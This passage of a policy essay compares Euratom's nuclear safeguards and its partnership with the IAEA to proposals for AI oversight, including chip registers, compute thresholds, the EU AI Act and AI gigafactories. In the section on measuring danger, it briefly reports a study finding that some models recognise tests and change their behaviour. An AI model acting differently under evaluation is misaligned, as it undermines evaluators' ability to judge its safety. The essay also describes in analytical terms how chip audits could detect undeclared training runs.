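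Under INFCIRC/193, operators report to Euratom, which keeps central accounts and sends monthly reports to the IAEA. The IAEA must take account of how effective Euratom's system is, and both must avoid unnecessary duplication. A protocol to the agreement allowed the IAEA to do much of its work by observing Euratom's inspectors.

Under the first arrangements, the IAEA and Euratom duplicated each other's work. In plants with natural or low-enriched uranium, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom did, and they observed the Euratom inspectors. At enrichment plants and at plants that handled fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two bodies worked as joint teams. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's bulletin, these teams systematically duplicated routine inspections and caused unnecessary costs. This was a poor use of IAEA staff in some of the world's most heavily inspected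 countries. The IAEA is responsible for far more countries than Euratom. According to the IAEA (2025), it carried out more than 3,000 inspections in 2024 in the 190 states where it applies safeguards.

On 28 April 1992 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, and the European energy commissioner agreed on the New Partnership Approach. Its main principle was "one job, one person". If a task needs one inspector, one inspector does it for both Euratom and the IAEA, with quality checks so that each can rely on the result. The two bodies also share laboratories, research and training, and use equipment in place of inspectors where they can. Each still decides for itself what it has to check and draws its own conclusions.

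The partnership works less smoothly when inspections are random. Euratom has to take part in these inspections, which the IAEA may announce only 24 to 48 hours ahead, so it keeps inspectors on stand-by. Mildenstein also warns that the law becomes complicated if the IAEA tries to apply the "one job, one person" principle by doing the work without Euratom.

### The search for undeclared material

The INFCIRC/193 agreement mainly covered declared material, and the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq showed how much such agreements could miss. The IAEA had the right to request special inspections outside the usual places, but it rarely did so because member states strongly resisted. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol, and the version for Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons took effect on 30 April 2004.

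Under the Additional Protocol, IAEA inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site, sometimes with less than two hours' notice, and take environmental samples at other places they specify. Governments must report research on the fuel cycle that involves no nuclear material, their ten-year plans and, on request, their trade in certain nuclear equipment. Euratom reports on matters such as uranium mines, and shares responsibility with governments for describing the buildings on each site. Mildenstein calls Euratom little more than an "information broker" in this area. So the IAEA can now look for more than Euratom does, although Euratom has stronger powers over companies.

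The 2021 warning shows how the two systems can help each other. During a visit under the Additional Protocol, IAEA inspectors found undeclared nuclear material in a member state. The operator had reported it as used up, discarded or transferred to waste, so it was no longer in the accounts, but it was still on the site, in poor storage. Mildenstein argues that this was probably a failure of the operator's accounting rather than a diversion. The IAEA passed on its findings, and the Commission issued the warning in June 2021.

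This material was missing from Euratom's accounts because the operator had written it off, and closer checks of those accounts might not have revealed it. The IAEA found it but had no sanction suited to a careless company. Its board can report a state to the United Nations Security Council or suspend the IAEA's assistance, and neither would have been a sensible response to badly stored waste.

Euratom and the IAEA have yet to settle how far the IAEA should assess each country as a whole. Under its "state-level concept", the IAEA plans its inspections around everything it knows about a country, including its industry and research. But Euratom's members have transferred their safeguards powers to the Community, while the IAEA's assessments are in principle a matter between the IAEA and each state. It is therefore unclear when the IAEA should deal with the Commission and when with the national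 government. The IAEA's plans for each state are also internal documents, whereas the detailed arrangements under INFCIRC/193 are legally binding. Mildenstein wants the Commission to check that treating members differently does not become discrimination.

She works for the Commission, which could lose influence if the IAEA dealt more with governments, but her concern is how to apply the state-level concept rather than whether to have it. The EU supported the concept at the IAEA's board in June 2026, according to *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026), a statement from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The EU also called Additional Protocols "indispensable" for credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material.

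### Do Europeans inspect themselves?

An old objection to Euratom is that it lets Europeans inspect themselves. The 1958 agreement with the United States allowed this, and the Commission is still responsible for promoting the industry it inspects. The objection is partly answered by the fact that the inspectors work for the Commission, not for the governments whose plants they visit. This protects an inspection in Germany, for example, from pressure by the German government, but it would not reassure anyone who suspected the Europeans of acting together.

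Article 3 of INFCIRC/193 requires the IAEA's verification to include its own "independent measurements and observations", and the 1992 partnership left the agency free to reach its own conclusions. The IAEA has carried out some unannounced inspections alone, without telling the Commission beforehand. In the 2021 case it found something that the European accounts did not show, which suggests that it is independent in practice.

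The IAEA still depends on Euratom in some ways. It receives most of its accounting data through the Commission, and if one inspector takes a measurement for both bodies, any mistake in it affects both. The Community and the states must also consent to the inspectors the IAEA sends. In France, where IAEA safeguards are voluntary, Euratom covers all civil material, but the IAEA inspects only certain civil installations. The objection therefore still partly applies to the French civil sites the IAEA does not inspect.

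## What Euratom offers as a model for AI

Writers on AI governance often borrow from nuclear history but seldom from Euratom. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Many of them discuss the IAEA as a model, but the review does not discuss Euratom. Other proposals start from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the organisation through which governments shared early communications satellites. Nobody seems to have published a developed plan for AI based mainly on Euratom, so most of the comparisons below have no counterpart in the AI literature.

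Hatz argues that a nuclear precedent can be useful even where nuclear technology and AI differ, because we also learn from finding out why a policy would not carry over. Euratom is well suited to this because so much of it failed.

Her review also leaves out ABACC, the other regional nuclear inspectorate. Argentina and Brazil had both built enrichment plants outside international safeguards, and they set up ABACC in 1991 to check each other. Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants. The two governments and ABACC then signed a joint agreement with the IAEA. The Middle East has no such body, although a 2008 article considered a Middle Eastern Euratom.

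### Counting chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes a detailed case for an international AI agency that would set safety standards for the most capable models, monitor whether companies follow them, and share the benefits of the technology. Belfield disagrees with critics who say that AI is intangible software and so can't be inspected like uranium. He concedes that a finished model is intangible, but argues that training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. He expected that by 2030 the largest training run could use 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. The equipment also comes from very few suppliers. Only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making AI chips, whereas the nuclear goods on international export control lists have between 6 and 59 manufacturers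 each.

Chips would be easier to account for than plutonium. A data centre could use the same calculation as a Euratom operator, and because chips come in whole units and can carry serial numbers, its records should match the physical count exactly. If the records list 100,000 chips and inspectors find 99,000, the difference cannot be a weighing error. Belfield's plan includes a register of advanced chips with unique identifiers, followed by random audits.

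The amount of computing in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. If training achieves 40 per cent of that rate, the 1,000 missing chips would need over nine months to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk". They would need almost eight years to reach 10<sup>26</sup>, which Belfield describes as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. The full set of 100,000 chips would reach 10<sup>26</sup> in about a month.

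Unlike plutonium, which has to leave its declared container to be used in a bomb, chips can train an undeclared model without leaving their declared data centre. A cheat would therefore do better to leave them there, and inspectors would have to check what the chips are doing as well as how many there are. Belfield describes one proposal in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. The method shows whether a chip is in use without revealing what it is computing, so the operator would still have to explain the work.

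Chip accounting also stops being useful once a model exists, because its weights, the numbers that training produces, fit on a few disks and can be copied by anyone who obtains them. Hatz reports that even researchers who favour controlling chips accept that this danger has no direct nuclear parallel, and that chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. The IAEA can keep treating 8 kilograms of plutonium as significant, but a threshold for computing has to fall if developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling after big advances in algorithms or in training across scattered sites.

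### Measuring danger

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" also object that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Belfield replies that tests of each new generation of models will supply the evidence. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, is more doubtful. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but there is no equivalent way to measure AI capabilities. A test can show that a model can help with a cyberattack, for example, but cannot prove that it can't. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, with up to 80 per cent accuracy in one study Rost cites, and change their behaviour. Tests can therefore settle the disagreement between governments only if they find dangerous capabilities.

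Euratom avoided this problem because its inspectors check only quantities and declared uses and never try to measure danger. A similar AI inspectorate could use existing kinds of evidence to check how many chips a company has, which training runs it has reported, and whether it protects its model weights as promised. A government could not learn from these checks whether the resulting model was safe. Someone else would have to judge that with the imperfect tests available.

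Another criticism is that the IAEA has failed and is a poor model for anything. Belfield answers that most assessments credit it with considerable success in building agreement on safeguards and detecting violations. Rost agrees about detection but notes that consequences follow slowly. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the underlying violations. The criticism applies less to Euratom, which can act directly against a company, though it has never had to confront a member state determined to build a secret bomb.

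### The AI Office compared with Euratom

Europe already has a supranational supervisor for AI. The European Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the rules for these models and impose fines.

| | Euratom safeguards | AI Act rules for general-purpose models |
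|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Holders of civil nuclear material in a member state | Companies that put a model on the EU market, wherever their headquarters are |
| Early notice | Full design details at least 200 days before material arrives | Within two weeks of reaching 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or of learning that a model will do so |
| Routine checks | Monthly reports, yearly stocktaking and inspections | Technical documentation, with no routine inspections |
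| Access | All relevant places, data and people, at all times | Documents on request, and access to the model or its source code for an evaluation |
| Sanctions | From a warning to removal of the material, but no fines | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher; the Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model |
| Military use | Exempt | Exempt if exclusively military, defence or national security |

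The AI Office has better penalties than Euratom because it can fit a fine to a moderate offence, for which Euratom has little beyond a warning. But the Office is weaker at finding offences. Euratom inspects routinely, while the AI Office may evaluate a model only if the company's documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The Office also learns of models late, because most duties depend on putting the model on the market. A developer that trains a powerful model for its own use therefore has far fewer duties under the AI Act.

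Belfield's proposals would close part of that gap. Companies would tell the government before starting a large training run, then submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need permission. Inspectors could then ask for monitoring features in a data centre before the builders finish it, as Euratom's early design declarations allow for nuclear facilities.

The rest of the AI Act depends much more on national governments. Rost rates its accountability as "strained", partly because providers of high-risk systems mostly assess themselves, and partly because only three of the 27 member states had designated both required national authorities by early 2025. A later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, deferred key obligations. Euratom did not have to wait for member states to set up inspectorates, because the Commission employed its own inspectors. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models are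 also enforced centrally, which is a good reason to expect them to work more evenly than the others.

Like Euratom, the AI Office promotes the technology it supervises. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* describes a forum of developers, investors and researchers that advises on a European Frontier AI Initiative, meant to make Europe competitive in the most capable models. Euratom could have lost its American fuel if its inspections had been lax. The AI Office has no supplier that could penalize it in this way, so if strict supervision and faster growth conflict, the only pressure for strictness will come from the law and public opinion.

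Euratom and the AI Act both exempt military uses, which leaves a similar gap in what each can monitor. Euratom's inspectors are unsure how much plutonium France has in total, and a register of civil chips would leave governments just as unsure about each other's total computing power. The AI Act does at least cover a model that a company sells to both civilian customers and an army, because it exempts only models used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

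### A regional inspectorate under a worldwide one

Euratom passes its members' accounts to the IAEA, which can still take its own measurements. An AI inspectorate in Europe could supply information to a worldwide agency in the same way. Under Belfield's plan, the worldwide agency would monitor companies and data centres, so it could share inspections with the regional body and check its results. Belfield contrasts this with a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which an international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, broadly as existing bodies do in aviation and shipping. Under that plan, the organisation's certification would cover the regional inspectorate too.

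Both versions would need common units. Euratom and the IAEA can exchange accounts because both count grams of plutonium and uranium. For AI, the units could be chips and computing operations, but chip generations differ so much that someone would have to keep an agreed table for converting between them.

The larger problem is that most frontier AI is outside the EU. The EU hosts about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States almost 75 per cent, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI cited by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Cooperating with Euratom saved the IAEA a significant amount of work because Western Europe had so many nuclear plants. A worldwide AI agency would save very little work by cooperating with Europeans if American and Chinese data centres had no inspectors.

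For the United States and China, ABACC is probably a better precedent than Euratom. Argentina and Brazil were rivals, and they started visiting each other's plants without a common parliament or court. But they had already begun to repair their relations before they created ABACC, and neither had a lead in nuclear weapons to protect. According to Hatz, a study by Boudreaux and colleagues argues that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international atomic control in the 1940s because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. Chinese officials could make the same complaint about an AI agreement that froze the present distribution of chips.

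### Seven gigafactories

The EU pools computing power through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, and Euratom was using joint undertakings as a legal form long before EuroHPC existed. EuroHPC began with publicly funded supercomputers. In 2026 the Council extended its mandate to "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models, and on 30 July 2026 EuroHPC invited consortia to build up to seven of them. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists minimum sizes of 75,000 advanced chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of the other three, or 600,000 in all.

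Companies will build and run the sites. The EU and the participating governments will buy computing time from them in advance, which gives investors a guaranteed customer. EuroHPC expects this to attract more than 20 billion euros of private money (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The EU and its member states would provide up to 10 billion. This is sounder than Euratom's reactor programme in one respect, because officials no longer have to pick a technology and hope that industry wants it.

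EuroHPC expects the plan's sites to be in at least seven member states. Spreading them out makes it easier to win votes and may help with finding electricity, but a similar dispersal was a drawback for Euratom's research centre. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, warns that when the first gigafactories open in 2027 or 2028, the largest foreign data centres could each have about 50 times as much computing power as one of them. By 2030 the ratio could be 200.

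The funding depends on governments agreeing again. Open Future puts the firm EU commitment at only about 1 billion euros, which member states are expected to match, and most of the public funding must come from the EU budget that starts in 2028. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from entrepreneurs and scientists, warns that whatever this budget leaves out will not exist before 2035. Eighteen member states have joined the procurement, according to european.cloud (2026). In November EuroHPC moved the deadline for one of its two lots to 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). A delay of a few months is far less serious than Euratom's crisis of the 1960s, but even short delays matter because chips lose value much faster than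 reactors.

It is also unclear who will use the machines. The European technology think tank interface notes that American clusters of this size usually rely on a large AI developer as their main customer, and that Europe has too few such developers to fill the planned capacity. Similarly, no national industry was waiting to buy Euratom's Orgel reactor. Gigafactories are more adaptable, because hospitals, banks and universities can rent the chips for smaller jobs if nobody wants to train frontier models there. The EU is also trying to create demand. The Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) announced a competition that will fund a single project to train a frontier model.

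The Centre for Future Generations has proposed going further with a "CERN for AI", a joint undertaking that would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over its first three years and carry out research itself. Its later proposal for a Frontier AI Initiative also calls for pooling resources with like-minded countries outside the EU. Fusion research gives this approach some support, since Euratom's scientists cooperated well on a shared machine. But fusion had no market, whereas a successful frontier model would be valuable immediately, and the members would have to agree on who could sell it.

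The CERN plan's budget of 35 billion euros may also be much too small. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by a group of economists, computer scientists and former politicians, concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models because a successful European project would be so expensive. *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič, 2026), a Czech commentary, reports the strategy's estimate that a serious attempt to catch up would cost about 800 billion euros over three years, more than twenty times the CERN plan's budget. The two budgets are for different things, since a research institute does not have to match every product of the American companies. Still, a shared laboratory with the smaller budget should not be expected to free Europe from foreign suppliers.

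### Chips, models and bargaining power

In 1958 Euratom accepted controls in exchange for American uranium. Belfield proposes a similar exchange for AI, in which only countries with a certified system for regulating frontier models could import advanced chips. Europe would be vulnerable to this condition because the chips for its planned AI gigafactories will be American, as Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid to catch up*. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure the chips. The letters follow from the EU's trade deal with the United States, according to *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

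That deal already has a faint resemblance to the bargain of 1958. In their joint statement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to adopt security requirements in line with American ones, so that the technology would not leak to "destinations of concern". These requirements are about where chips go and have little to do with whether the models trained on them are safe. A supplier can use its leverage either to demand oversight or to weaken it. In the 1950s the American government wanted Europe to have a strong inspectorate, but Rost now finds that American pressure for deregulation has influenced how the EU implements the AI Act.

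Events in 2026 showed how exposed Europe is to decisions made abroad. On 12 June the American government temporarily restricted foreigners' access to the two most capable models of the American developer Anthropic, which switched them off for all its customers. Nič points out that the measure was not aimed at Europe, but European companies and authorities lost the models anyway. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received access three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Six days after that report, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, called for pacing frontier AI models, but most of the companies she would have to slow down are outside the EU.

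ENISA's wait also shows a difference between AI and nuclear fuel. Euratom took physical possession of American uranium, so a later dispute could stop new deliveries but not remove the fuel already in reactors. Many European users of American AI have no such stock. They send requests to a model that its developer can switch off within hours. Chips in a European data centre are more like delivered fuel, although they go out of date and need replacing.

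Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips. The September strategy recommends that an alliance of willing member states use such chokepoints, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say...*. The strategy also sets a target of 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030. Shamir and Negele (2025), in *RAND Europe's Response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, advise the EU to make itself indispensable in parts of the supply chain instead of trying to be independent in all of them. Using ASML as leverage is risky, because its machines contain American technology and the United States has already pressed the Netherlands to restrict their export.

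The strategy's more practical idea is "compute for access". American and Chinese companies are short of places to build data centres quickly. A European country would offer land, fast permits and electricity, and in return the company would guarantee access to its best models on the same terms its customers at home get. Nič explains that the data centre would make the promise enforceable, because a company that broke it could lose its favourable electricity supply and, in the extreme case, its chips. The promise would be harder to enforce if the company's own government ordered it to restrict access, as happened in June.

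In such contracts, a host government could also require the company to register its chips, report large training runs and admit European inspectors, much as the United States attached conditions to the uranium it supplied. Companies could build elsewhere if the terms were too strict, so European governments would have to agree on them in advance. Otherwise, the country with the lightest rules would get the data centres.
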